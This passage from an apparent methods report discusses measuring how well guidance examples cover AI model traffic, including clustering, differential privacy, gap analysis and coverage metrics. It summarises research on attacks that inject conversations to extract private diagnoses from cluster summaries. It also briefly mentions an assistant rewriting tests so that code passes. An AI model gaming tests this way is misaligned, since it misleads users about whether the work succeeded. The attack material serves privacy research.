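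These staff can see much more of the rare traffic than Anthropic's published figures show. They could find the three small clusters of harmful requests in the example above and check whether the developer's twelve examples fit them. When Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer in October 2024, Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude did so, because they didn't expect to have anticipated every risk. A similar run could show which new situations need guidance examples.

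### How far off the coverage figure could be

An analyst who knows how much traffic is missing can calculate the range in which true coverage must lie. Let d be the share of traffic removed, c the coverage of what remains, and u the unknown coverage of the removed part. Then

C = c(1 − d) + u × d

Since u lies between 0 and 1,

c(1 − d) ≤ C ≤ c(1 − d) + d

Suppose the developer removes 12% of traffic and finds 80% coverage on the rest. If the examples cover none of the removed traffic, true coverage is 0.80 × 0.88 = 70.4%. If they cover all of it, true coverage is 82.4%. The range is always as wide as the share of traffic removed. Here, true coverage could be up to 9.6 points lower than reported but at most 2.4 points higher.

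The same formula works for excluded customers if the analyst wants to measure coverage of all traffic. If those customers account for half of it, 80% coverage on the other half means that true coverage is between 40% and 90%, a range so wide that it is close to useless. The share d also has to use the same unit and weights as c.

Few published usage reports give d, so readers usually can't calculate the range. A developer could publish d without revealing anything about the deleted clusters. It could also narrow the range by having authorised staff check a random sample of the removed conversations. If the examples covered about half of that sample, the estimate for all traffic would be about 76%.

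The range allows only for missing traffic, not for conversations like the café owner's, which stay in the data but end up in the wrong cluster.

### Differential privacy

Clio's privacy depends on how well language models follow instructions to leave things out. Differential privacy is stricter and mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the published result. If someone removed your conversation from the data, every possible result would be about as likely as before, so a reader could learn very little about whether it was included.

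Let M be a procedure that includes some randomness, and let x and x′ be two datasets that differ by one conversation. M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. Apart from the small allowance δ, one conversation can make a result at most about 11% more likely at ε = 0.1, 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1, and 148 times as likely at ε = 5.

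The usual way to protect a count is to add random noise. In one common method, the probability of adding the whole number n is proportional to e^(−ε|n|). At ε = 1, the noise changes the count by at most 2 93% of the time, so an analyst would usually report a cluster of 50 conversations as a number from 48 to 52.

Descriptions are harder to protect than counts, because a single unusual conversation can change the wording of a sentence. Tamkin and colleagues gave this as their reason for not offering a formal guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, built a system that offers one by restricting what the language model sees when it writes the descriptions:

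1. The system summarises each conversation and embeds the summary, much as Clio does.
2. A differentially private version of k-means finds the cluster centres. The system then assigns each conversation to its nearest centre.
3. The system adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters that fall below a minimum. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent keywords.
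4. A language model writes the cluster's title and description from those keywords alone.

The total ε is the sum of the values for the separate steps. The fixed keyword list must also come from a private procedure or from public data. The model in the last step never receives a conversation, so its output cannot weaken the privacy guarantee.

#### What the guarantee costs

Liu and colleagues compared their system with a simplified version of Clio, which they wrote because Clio's code isn't public. They ran both on LMSYS-Chat-1M and measured how many of the topics in the simplified Clio's summaries also appeared in their own system's private summaries.

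| Privacy setting | ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Topics recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | – | 90.7% |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 72.3% |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 46.1% |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 27.1% |
| High | 2 | 1 | 7.8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strictest. Even the strictest setting is fairly loose by the formal definition, with a total ε of 5 once the cluster sizes and keyword list are included.

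Liu and colleagues think the private clustering is a main cause of the loss, because with more noise it produces fewer usable centres and places many of them badly. This is a serious problem for measuring coverage because conversations whose own centre has disappeared go to the nearest remaining one, so d could be small even though most topics are gone.

A language model also preferred the private summaries to the simplified Clio's in 62–70% of comparisons. But Liu and colleagues' examples suggest that this preference is a poor guide to coverage. In one conversation, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio filed it under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and the private system under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". An analyst could match the first title to a guidance example about languages, but could do nothing useful with the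 second. Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would notice the loss of detail more readily than the model did.

Another test checked whether someone could tell from the summaries that a particular sensitive conversation was in the data. The private system scored 0.53 and the simplified Clio 0.58, where 0.5 is pure guessing, so neither leaked much in this test. The private system's formal guarantee covers each conversation separately, so people who use an assistant every day get weaker protection than the value of ε suggests.

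### Private details in cluster summaries

Two studies from 2026 tested whether heuristic protections, which come without a mathematical guarantee, let private details through.

Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations. He then clustered the conversations and described each cluster by quoting from it. Of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings, 50 had descriptions that leaked at least one. Mehta used his own simple system, whereas Clio asks a model to paraphrase, so the result mainly shows that quoting users in cluster summaries risks exposing private information.

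Mehta then required at least 25 conversations per cluster and used software to blank out anything matching the patterns of emails, phone numbers and similar strings, and nothing leaked. He didn't test the two measures separately, but the blanking probably prevented most of the leaks, because its patterns included the planted strings and a summary can leak by quoting from a large cluster as easily as from a small one.

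The experiment also measures what a minimum cluster size removes. The number of published clusters fell 41%, from 54 to 32, but the number of planted strings in the underlying conversations fell only about 7%, from 1,835 to 1,699. Since Mehta planted the strings at random, the minimum probably removed about 7% of the conversations. With d at 7%, the range for coverage is fairly narrow, but a developer looking for situations without an example would be missing two fifths of the clusters.

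*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a copy of Clio against an attacker who tried to learn a target's diagnosis from the published cluster summaries. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the data. The test data consisted of invented medical chats mixed into 1,000 real conversations from WildChat.

Without the summaries, the attacker's best guess was right for 22% of targets. With them, it was right for 34% to 81%, depending on which language models ran the system and how the attacker read the summaries. With Claude models, the range was 34–39%. An attacker who answered only when confident was almost always right, and could answer for 65% of targets when the system ran on the most vulnerable models and 17% when it ran on Claude.

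The attack became much less effective as the dataset grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of diagnoses extracted with confidence fell from 26% in a dataset of 1,000 conversations to 8% at 10,000 and 2% at 100,000. Clio's published run on general use had a million conversations, so the same attack would probably succeed even less often there. But Annamalai and colleagues argue that even a few leaks are a serious breach if the attacker can be certain of them.

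Annamalai and colleagues ran Clio's final audit on 163 cluster summaries from which the attacker had extracted a diagnosis. The audit flagged none of them and gave more than half of them its top privacy rating, on the grounds that ages, genders and common illnesses are too general to identify anyone. Tamkin and colleagues' finding of no private information in the cluster summaries depends on the same kind of rating, so it is weak evidence that the summaries are safe from an attacker who already knows something about the target.

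Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic before publication. They say Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk but commented on whether such an attack was feasible in practice. They also say it was exploring tighter access restrictions and better filters for sensitive content when summarising conversations and describing clusters. For the 2026 pilot, Anthropic carried out an additional privacy audit of the data it shared with outside researchers. Annamalai and colleagues quote its conclusion that the testers could not re-identify any users or find a violation of Anthropic's threat model, its list of the attacks it aims to withstand. They object that this model leaves out people who add conversations of their own, and that giving more researchers access makes such an attack more attractive.

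The same attack did worse against Liu and colleagues' private system. At ε = 25, a very weak privacy guarantee, only 15–51% of the attacker's confident answers were right. One reason is that the noise can make the system name a disease that nobody in the cluster mentioned. This protects patients, but an analyst measuring coverage would see health topics that weren't in the traffic.

### Privacy against detail

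Details that could identify someone often determine which guidance example applies. An example about medication for a child can't be matched to a conversation if the summary omits the patient's age. Anthropic's proposed filters could therefore make coverage harder to measure in sensitive areas. Google's system for analysing conversations already removes health information before sorting them, according to Annamalai and colleagues. In the invented example set, 29 of the 40 examples concern health, distress or harm, so such filters would affect most of them.

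A developer can avoid much of this conflict by measuring coverage internally and publishing only counts. Suppose it sorts its 10,000 conversations into a fixed list of eight kinds, with each conversation in exactly one. Adding or removing a conversation then changes one count by one, so noise at ε = 1 is enough to protect all eight counts. The published count for the 50 harmful requests would usually be between 48 and 52, and the coverage figure would hardly change. Outsiders would still have to trust the developer's matching of examples to conversations, and they couldn't use the counts to learn about situations that the fixed list doesn't distinguish.

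## Comparing examples and traffic by category and cluster

A developer that has counted its traffic by category can count its guidance examples the same way and see where the two differ. This comparison, called a gap analysis, shows more than traffic coverage does, because coverage is the same whether a category has one example or twenty.

### Gap analysis step by step

1. The developer picks one list of categories for both sets.
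2. The same labeller, usually a language model, sorts the examples and a random sample of conversations into those categories.
3. People check a random sample of the labels from each set.
4. The developer works out each category's share of the traffic and its share of the examples, and puts them side by side.
5. It subtracts one share from the other and ranks the categories by the difference.

Suppose the invented developer has released a new version of its assistant. The traffic has changed, and the developer has rewritten its 40 examples and now uses seven categories.

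| Category | Share of traffic | Examples | Share of examples | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 35% | 2 | 5% | +30 |
| Writing | 25% | 4 | 10% | +15 |
| Factual questions | 20% | 6 | 15% | +5 |
| Other | 2% | 2 | 5% | −3 |
| Personal advice | 12% | 8 | 20% | −8 |
| Health | 5% | 8 | 20% | −15 |
| Crisis | 1% | 10 | 25% | −24 |

Every category has at least one example, so traffic coverage is 100% if an example counts as covering all traffic in its category. But the examples are spread unevenly relative to traffic, with the largest shortfall in coding and the largest surplus in crisis.

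This ranking can make small categories easy to miss. A category with 1% of the traffic and no examples would have a gap of only 1 percentage point and end up in the middle of the table. The developer should therefore list categories without examples separately.

#### Why both sets need the same labeller

If staff label the examples by hand and a model labels the conversations, some gaps may only reflect a difference between the labellers. Suppose staff filed ten examples under crisis, but the model would have put four of them under personal advice. If the model labelled both sets, personal advice would have 30% of the examples and crisis 15%. Personal advice would then have the largest surplus, at 18 points, and crisis would drop to third.

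The labeller should also see the same kind of text from both sets. A guidance example often includes the desired response and the reasons for it. If those reasons discuss honesty, the labeller may file the example under ethics, even if the user only asked for a cover letter. Showing the labeller only the situation avoids this.

A single labeller still makes mistakes. If it makes the same mistakes on both sets, the categories blur and the sets look more alike than they are. Uneven accuracy is worse, because it can make gaps appear where none exist. This is quite likely because guidance examples are short and clear, while real conversations often wander. So people need to check labels from both sets, and a good score on the examples alone doesn't show that the comparison is sound.

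### Total variation distance

Total variation distance sums up all the gaps in one number. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares:

TV = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

where pₖ is category k's share of the traffic and qₖ its share of the examples. For the table above, the differences add up to 30 + 15 + 5 + 3 + 8 + 15 + 24 = 100 points, so the distance is 0.50. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have no category in common. The formula halves the sum because a surplus in one category always means a shortfall somewhere else, and the sum counts both.

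The distance is the fraction of examples that the developer would have to move to other categories to match the traffic exactly, which here is half, or 20 out of 40. It is also the largest difference in share between the traffic and the examples for any group of categories. The group with the largest difference here is coding, writing and factual questions, which together make up 80% of the traffic and 30% of the examples.

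Even 40 examples drawn at random from the developer's traffic would have an average distance of about 0.13 from it, so a set this small shouldn't be expected to reach 0. Labelling errors, by contrast, can reduce the measured distance. If the labeller picked a random category for a tenth of the items in both sets, the measured distance would fall from 0.50 to 0.45.

The distance also depends on the category list. Suppose both coding examples are again about breaking into computers, and such requests make up 1% of all traffic. If the developer splits coding into security and everything else, ordinary coding has 34% of the traffic and no examples, and the distance rises to 0.54. Splitting a category can never lower the distance, so a comparison between two example sets is fair only if both use the same list.

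#### Why 0.50 is not a defect in itself

To match the traffic as closely as possible, the developer would include 14 examples about coding, 10 about writing, 8 about factual questions, 5 about personal advice, 2 about health, 1 in the "other" category and none about people in crisis.

This would be a bad way to use 40 examples, because examples belong where the right answer is in doubt. A request to fix a loop doesn't need one, since the right response is obvious. But when a user says they can't see a way forward, thoughtful people may disagree about how soon the assistant should suggest a helpline and whether it should keep talking about the problem. OpenAI deliberately writes many of its own examples for such cases. A good example set therefore usually won't closely match the traffic it is meant for.

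A large distance isn't a sign of quality either, since a set of 40 examples about horoscopes would score close to 1. The 30-point gap in coding is also still worth checking. An assistant that can't get a program to pass its tests might rewrite the tests, which the user might or might not want. If 5% of coding conversations raise a question about the right response, they make up 1.75% of all traffic, more than the whole crisis category. The developer can only find out how many do by reading a sample of coding conversations.

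### When a category has no examples

Another common way to compare two distributions is Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

For the table, Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.79. If the developer replaces the two "other" examples with two more about coding, the example set becomes slightly closer to the traffic, and total variation distance falls from 0.50 to 0.47. But Kullback-Leibler divergence becomes infinite, because the formula now divides the 2% of traffic in "other" by zero. A gap analysis is supposed to find categories without examples, so a measure that becomes infinite when there is one is of little use here.

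Analysts sometimes add a small number to every count to avoid the zero, but then the result depends on the number they picked. Swapping P and Q doesn't help much, because the divergence is then infinite whenever a category has examples but no sampled conversations, which can easily happen with examples about very rare situations.

Jensen-Shannon distance avoids the problem by measuring the divergence of each distribution from the average of the two, then taking the square root of the mean of those divergences. The average is above zero wherever either distribution is, so the result is always finite. With base-2 logarithms, the distance ranges from 0 to 1, and for the table it is 0.51. It works well for comparing several sets of examples with the same traffic. Total variation distance is easier to explain to the people writing the examples, because it translates directly into a number of examples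 to move.

### A benchmark compared with users' questions

*LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) applies the same procedure to a benchmark, a standard set of test questions used to compare models. It compares about 3,100 questions from the climate benchmark ClimaQA with about 6,100 climate questions that people asked chatbots. The users' questions came from WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ClimateQ&A, a climate chatbot for the French public.

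A language model sorted both sets into 25 topics. It saw only the question from each benchmark item and the first message from each conversation. It could give a question up to three topics in order of relevance, and earlier topics got more weight. If it gave two topics, the first got two thirds of the weight and the second got one third.

The share of questions about atmospheric science and climate processes was about 63 percentage points higher in the benchmark than among users. Total variation distance can't be smaller than the largest single gap, so here it is at least about 0.63. Users asked much more about climate policy and the energy transition, which the benchmark hardly covered. About 60% of the benchmark questions were factual lookups, roughly 40 points more than among users, who more often asked for advice or help writing something like a report or an email.

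Liu, Xie and Jiang then repeated the comparison using only questions about atmospheric science. The differences in the kind of help remained, so the benchmark's narrow choice of topics doesn't fully explain them. The hypothetical developer could likewise compare examples and traffic within coding alone. Even if the number of coding examples matched the traffic, they would cover little of it if they were all about one unusual kind of request.

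To check the labels, six people labelled samples from a set of 150 items. The overlap between the model's topics and theirs averaged 0.71, where 1 means identical sets of topics. The people's agreement with each other on topics was 0.59 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Errors of this size could account for a gap of 3 or 4 points, but not plausibly for one of 63. The main results also held when the researchers changed the weights and when they used an earlier version of the topic list.

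The three sources of user questions covered topics in very similar proportions, with cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.98 (1 means identical proportions). These similarities are a useful baseline for the benchmark, because its difference from real traffic would mean little if two samples of real traffic differed from each other just as much.

A mismatch is more worrying in a benchmark than in an example set, because people tend to read a benchmark score as a sign of how well a model will serve its users. But ClimaQA is meant to test graduate-level climate science, so some of the gap is intentional.

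Other studies suggest that benchmarks lean towards technical work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) matched 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks to 1,016 US occupations and found the tasks much more concentrated in programming than employment or economic value is. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) finds that public benchmarks favour code, mathematics and factual recall over tasks such as adjusting the tone of a text, and points out that technical tasks may be easier to score automatically. Guidance examples probably lean away from technical work, because the people who write them look for disputed questions rather than the checkable ones that benchmark builders want.

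### Tests built around a company's requests

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal platform at T-Tech where more than 200 applications send requests, mostly in Russian, to language models. The company wanted to replace many of these models with one, so it needed tests that resembled what the applications actually sent. It built both the tests and the new model around its own traffic.

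A random sample matches the traffic well but is repetitive, because many applications send the same template repeatedly with a different name or number filled in. Tsymboi and colleagues compared several ways to get more variety. The table shows the average difference in wording between two sampled prompts, and the sample's Jensen-Shannon distance from the traffic by task type and by the application that sent the request.

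| Sampling method | Variety | Distance by task | Distance by application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.653 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Always add the most dissimilar prompt | 0.944 | 0.019 | 0.683 |
| By template | 0.953 | 0.015 | 0.281 |

The template method blanks out the parts of prompts that vary and groups prompts that are then nearly identical. Each group gets places in the sample in proportion to the square root of its size, which leaves more room for less common requests than a random sample would. A template that appears 10,000 times gets 10 times as many places as one that appears 100 times, while a random sample would give it about 100 times as many.

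The middle row shows why one category list may not be enough. That sample matches the traffic almost perfectly by task but is far from it by application. An example set could have the same problem if it covers a reasonable spread of topics but includes hardly any examples involving the product that most people use. Repeating the gap analysis with a second list, such as product or language, would reveal this problem.

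The company's model for sorting requests by task agreed with human labellers in 90.6% to 99.6% of cases, depending on the task. This counts only requests on which the humans had reached a consensus, so it leaves out the hardest ones. Two separate batches of traffic differed by at most 3 percentage points in any category, a total variation distance of about 0.06. The invented developer could calculate the same distance between two months of its own traffic. Gaps between its examples and its traffic aren't worth much attention if they are no larger than the usual change from month to month.

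Matching a test to traffic is harder when somebody has to write the correct answers. To test how well models use tools, the company sampled 1,000 requests and dropped about 28%, either because people couldn't agree on which answers to accept or because the answer was free text that software couldn't check. The test therefore underrepresents requests with no clear answer, the kind that guidance examples are for.

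Tsymboi and colleagues also had people review 2,500 model responses and name the main failure in each. Breaking an instruction or a required format accounted for 37.9% of failures. Classification accounted for 36.0% of failures but more than half of the requests. A developer choosing by traffic share alone would have started with classification, but the company put particular effort into instruction following because of these results and because software can check it.

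The study gives some evidence of how much it helps to match training data to traffic. The company released a second version of its model, trained the same way but without internal data. On the main test built from company traffic, this version scored 66.8, the version trained with internal data scored 69.6, and a model about seven times larger scored 65.8. The two versions scored about the same on most other tests. Matching the request mix seems to have helped a little on requests like the company's and hardly at all elsewhere. These were mostly routine office tasks, so the result is only weak evidence about guidance for difficult judgements.

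### Coverage by cluster

A category list counts two examples about hacking as coverage of all coding. Clusters can reveal this kind of problem because no one chooses their boundaries in advance. The developer summarises and embeds its conversations, then groups them with k-means. It summarises and embeds each guidance example in the same way and assigns it to the nearest cluster centre.

Two different numbers can come out of this. Let k be the number of clusters, N the number of conversations and nⱼ the number in cluster j. Let aⱼ be 1 if cluster j contains an example and 0 if it doesn't. Then

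share of clusters with an example = (1/k) Σⱼ aⱼ

share of traffic in those clusters = (1/N) Σⱼ aⱼ nⱼ

Suppose 10,000 conversations form ten clusters, with 7,000 in three large clusters and 3,000 in seven small ones. Examples in only the small clusters would cover 70% of clusters but 30% of traffic, while examples in only the large ones would cover 30% of clusters but 70% of traffic. "70% coverage" could therefore describe either case. The share of traffic is traffic coverage as defined earlier, where an example covers every conversation in its cluster. The share of clusters gives rare and common kinds of request equal weight, so it tends to favour example sets full of unusual cases.

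K-means assigns an example to some cluster even if the example resembles nothing in the traffic. Before counting a cluster as covered, the developer should check that the example is about as close to the centre as the cluster's own conversations are.

#### Granularity

The number of clusters can change the result more than the examples do. With 20 clusters, 40 examples are enough to put at least one in each. With 2,000 clusters, 40 examples can reach at most 40 of them, or 2%, however well the developer chooses. Suppose the invented developer clusters a million conversations three times and gets these results:

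| Number of clusters | Clusters with an example | Share of clusters | Highest possible share | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 60% | 100% | 55% |
| 200 | 24 | 12% | 20% | 9% |
| 2,000 | 33 | 1.7% | 2% | 1.2% |

Broad clusters exaggerate how much traffic an example covers and narrow ones understate it, so none of these rows is the correct one. With only 20 clusters, one might be "help with letters and emails", and an example about a dishonest reference letter would be irrelevant to most of the traffic in it. With 2,000, thank-you notes to teachers and to colleagues might fall in separate clusters, though any sensible guidance about one would apply to the other.

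The developer should therefore report coverage at several granularities, alongside the highest possible share, because different granularities show different problems. Eight of the 20 broad clusters, with 45% of the traffic, have no example, so the example set misses large areas of use even on the most generous count. The 40 examples fall in only 33 of the 2,000 narrow clusters, so some of them are probably near-duplicates.

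Coverage can also be measured by concept instead of by cluster of conversations. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) scores how well benchmarks cover individual concepts that the researchers extracted from inside a language model. In data from Chatbot Arena, the site behind LMSYS-Chat-1M, step-by-step mathematics was among the best-covered concepts, and rejecting inappropriate requests was among the worst covered. Clio's clusters for the same site, by contrast, included a large group of requests for abusive content. The two analyses may have used different conversations, but the difference in units could also be part of the reason.

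#### Repeated runs

K-means can also produce different clusters depending on where its centres start. Suppose a developer runs it ten times with 200 clusters, and the share of traffic in clusters that contain an example ranges from 7% to 12%. If the developer published only the 12% result, its example set could appear to have improved when it hadn't changed. The developer should report the median and the range.

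The developer can learn more from the ten runs by tracking each conversation across all of them. For example, 5% of the traffic might share a cluster with an example in every run, 84% in none, and 11% in only some. The 84% is the best place to look for missing examples, because it stays uncovered regardless of where the clustering starts. The 11% probably lies near the edges of clusters, where a small shift decides whether a conversation counts as covered.

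### Policy Maps

Clusters show which traffic has no example nearby, but somebody still has to work out what those conversations have in common and what the model should do. *Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool for this, Policy Projector, designed to help people who write safety rules for language models see what their rules leave out.

A policy map has three layers:

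- A **case** is one input to the model together with its output.
- A **concept** describes a group of cases. It has a name, a definition and some example cases. "Medical advice" could be a concept.
- A **policy rule** says what the model should do when certain concepts are present. One rule in the paper says that if a text contains both medical advice and an endorsement, the model should remove the endorsement and add the source of the advice.

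The tool draws the cases as dots on a flat map, with similar outputs close together, and marks the concepts and rules on top. In the paper's invented walkthrough, a designer notices a group of dots far from the rest. These cases are about disputed territories, and no rule applies to them. The nearest concepts are "Weapons" and "Terrorism", which would be poor guides to a question about who owns an island. The designer writes a new concept and a rule that the model should stay neutral.

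A map like this separates two kinds of gap. Some cases match no concept, perhaps because nobody has thought about them. Others match a concept that no rule mentions, so somebody noticed the subject but hasn't said what to do. The if-part of a rule also serves as a written covering relation, because it specifies exactly which cases the rule applies to, whereas readers have to infer this from an ordinary guidance example.

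#### Finding concepts nobody has written

The tool can suggest missing concepts. It prompts a language model with the existing list to identify what else is in the cases, then groups the answers and has a model name each group. To test this, Lam and colleagues took 338 conversations in which people had tried to get harmful answers from a model, already labeled using a list of 18 concepts. They hid 8 of the concepts and checked whether the tool could find them again, and repeated this with five different selections.

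On average, one run recovered 40.0% of the hidden concepts, and three runs together recovered 72.5%. This is a good reason to repeat such a search, particularly since it cost about $0.13 and took about a minute. But more runs may not find everything. Three runs recovered slightly less than the 78% expected if every hidden concept had an independent 40% chance of turning up in each run, and the tool repeatedly missed "Adult content" and "Conspiracy theories & misinformation". Lam and colleagues suspect that it missed these subjects because their prompt asked for harms, and these are less obviously harmful than violence or threats. A developer looking for gaps in ordinary traffic would need a different prompt, since few everyday questions about the right response involve an obvious harm.

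#### Matching cases to concepts

Coverage figures from a policy map depend on whether the tool matches cases to concepts correctly. Lam and colleagues tested ten concepts with 30 cases each and found that the tool was right 85.8% of the time. It found 99.2% of the cases that belonged to a concept (its recall), but only 67.2% of the cases it matched belonged there (its precision). They accept the incorrect matches because a person reviews them. An analyst who only counted matches would overstate coverage, because at that precision only about 670 of 1,000 matched conversations would fit.

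The recall figure may also be too high. Up to half of the test cases for each concept were ones the tool had matched, though it matched only about 3% of the data on average. The test therefore included few of the unmatched cases, where any misses would be.

Some of the disagreement is unavoidable, because people also disagree about what counts as, say, a "severe family condition". Two of the researchers labelled the 300 cases separately and agreed with a kappa of 0.79. The tool's kappa was 0.67 with one researcher and 0.73 with the other.

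The model also may not follow a rule that matches. In a separate test, the researchers trained a model to leave out unwanted content such as name-calling, using five examples for each kind. The content still appeared in 31% of its responses, down from 72%.

#### The study with 12 experts

Twelve Apple employees who work on AI safety each tried the tool for an hour. They had to write rules for an imaginary feature that summarises emails and text messages, using 400 messages that people had written to provoke problems. They first spent five minutes looking for gaps in an existing list of harms, and four found none. With the tool, all 12 found possible gaps.

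The twelve participants wrote 24 rules and 31 new concepts, of which 28 were distinct ideas. One participant pointed out that the feature shouldn't block messages containing threats, because the person receiving a threat needs to know about it. A list of harms would be unlikely to suggest this, since the message would just count as violence. The participants' ideas overlapped so little that a thirteenth participant would probably have found more gaps.

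The study can't show how much of this was due to the tool. Everyone used the list before the tool, so they had more time and some practice when they saw the map. There was no comparison group, and all the participants worked for one company. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that the study doesn't support reliable quantitative conclusions about outcomes. They also tested the tool on hundreds of cases, while real usage data would contain millions.

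#### Whether to aim for full coverage

Lam and colleagues argue that people who write rules for a model should choose which behaviour matters most for its users and deliberately leave out the rest. They compare this to making a useful map. A map of the world that showed every centimetre would be out of date immediately and too detailed to navigate by.

This fits the category table, since a developer has no reason to write 14 coding examples just to match its traffic. But the argument holds only if the omissions are deliberate. A coverage figure doesn't show whether the developer examined a cluster and found it straightforward or whether nobody has looked at it.

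The developer can fix this by recording its decisions. At 200 clusters, it might report that 9% of traffic is in clusters with an example, 60% is in clusters where staff read a sample and decided the right response was obvious, and 31% is in clusters nobody has reviewed yet. It would then have to work through only that 31%, rather than the 91% without an example. It would have to repeat the reviews from time to time, because a cluster of routine requests can start to attract harder ones.

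## Measuring distance between examples and conversations

Clustering can put a conversation in a different cluster from its nearest example and in the same cluster as a more distant one. Analysts can avoid cluster boundaries by measuring the distance from each conversation to its nearest example.

The invented developer would summarise the situation in each conversation and each guidance example, embed all the summaries with the same model, and compute the cosine distance between every conversation and every example. Each conversation then has 40 distances, and the smallest is its nearest distance. Different ways of turning the 10,000 nearest distances into one coverage figure can give very different results.

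### Three measures of coverage

Suppose five conversations have nearest distances of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.60.

#### Mean distance

The simplest measure is one minus the average nearest distance:

C = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ dᵢ

where N is the number of conversations and dᵢ is the nearest distance of conversation i. The five distances add up to 1.50, so their average is 0.30 and coverage is 70%.

This measure only reflects how near each conversation is to the examples, so a score of 70% doesn't mean that the examples cover 70% of the conversations. The score can also rise a lot when the developer adds examples that aren't needed. If the developer adds near-copies of the three conversations closest to the existing examples, those conversations' distances fall to about zero and coverage rises to 79%. An example that halves the largest distance, from 0.60 to 0.30, raises coverage only to 76%, even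 though it does more to fill a gap.

#### A fixed cutoff

The analyst can instead choose a cutoff and report the share of conversations within it. At a cutoff of 0.3, three of the five conversations are close enough, so coverage is 60%. At 0.5 it is 80%.

This figure is a share of traffic, so it fits the coverage formula from the first section. But it depends heavily on the cutoff. Some embedding models place all texts closer together than others do, so a reasonable cutoff for one model may be far too strict for another. The analyst should report coverage at several cutoffs, as with cluster granularity.

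#### Nearest-neighbour coverage

A third measure adjusts the cutoff to how crowded each part of the traffic is. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* to test whether an image generator produces the full variety of real images. Here, the conversations replace the real images and the guidance examples replace the generated ones.

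For each conversation, the analyst finds the distance to its k-th nearest other conversation. The conversation counts as covered if at least one example lies within that distance of it. Coverage is the share of conversations that are covered. Naeem and colleagues set k to 5.

Suppose the five conversations have these radii:

| Distance to nearest example | Distance to fifth-nearest conversation | Covered? |
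|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.12 | Yes |
| 0.15 | 0.08 | No |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | No |

Coverage is 60%, as with the cutoff of 0.3, but the covered conversations are not all the same. The conversation at 0.15 is no longer covered. It might be a request to fix a loop, which so many users ask for that five other conversations are closer to it than any example is. The conversation at 0.45 is now covered because it is more unusual, and even its fifth-nearest neighbour is further away than its nearest example.

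Naeem and colleagues drew the balls around the real images because generated images include more outliers, which are far from everything else and so get very large balls. An older measure, improved recall, draws them around the generated images. When Naeem and colleagues added distorted images to sets of generated faces and bedrooms, recall rose by more than 11% and 15%, while coverage rose by less than 2%. The choice of where to draw the balls matters even more for guidance examples, because people who write them look for hard cases in many different subjects. With only 40 examples, a ball around an example about medication might have to extend to relationship advice to reach its fifth neighbour, and it would take in a lot of unrelated traffic.

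Even when the balls are drawn around conversations, a conversation unlike any other gets a large ball, so an example that has little to do with it can count as covering it. An analyst who wants to find rare situations that no example covers should check the plain distances too.

Nearest-neighbour coverage also doesn't measure how varied the examples are within one kind of situation. In *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models*, Fox, Swarup and Adiga (2025) found that coverage dropped clearly when they removed whole classes of images from a generated set, but hardly changed when they made the images within each class more alike. Eight near-identical health examples could score about as well as eight that differ in useful ways, as long as both sets land in the same balls.

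None of these nearest-neighbour measures is fully reliable. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of measures, including that of Naeem and colleagues, on simple cases with known correct answers, and all of them failed many of the tests. Räisä and colleagues advise users to find out which failures are likely in their own data, since a measure that fails on that data gives no useful information.

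### Mean distance in practice

Broestl, Struever and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Framework for Quantifying Semantic Test Coverage in RAG Systems*, apply the mean-distance measure to systems that answer questions using passages retrieved from a collection of documents. They use it to check whether a set of test questions covers the whole collection. They split the documents into 500-token passages, embed the passages and the questions, and calculate one minus the average distance from each passage to its nearest question.

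The problem has the same structure as measuring how well guidance examples cover traffic, with passages in place of conversations and test questions in place of examples.

#### Adding questions

In the first trial, a product team had written 31 test questions for 415 passages of documentation. Coverage was 69.4%, and four of the five clusters of passages had gaps. Broestl and colleagues had a language model write more questions about the themes of the poorly covered clusters, and coverage rose to 77.6%.

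The method found parts of the documentation that the team's questions had neglected, but the rise in coverage is weak evidence that the new questions were good. Adding a question can never increase a passage's distance to its nearest question, so coverage can only rise or stay the same. The model also wrote the new questions from the themes of the neglected passages, which made them likely to be close to those passages. A more informative test would add the same number of questions on randomly chosen themes and compare the two increases.

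When a developer has a model write guidance examples for its worst-covered clusters, the coverage figure will go up even if the new examples give bad advice.

#### A document about birds

In the second trial, Broestl and colleagues combined an index fund's prospectus with an unrelated document about bird species, and used five questions about the fund. The 55 passages formed three clusters. The two about the fund scored 86.5% and 87.4%, and the one about birds, which no question addressed, scored 43.2%.

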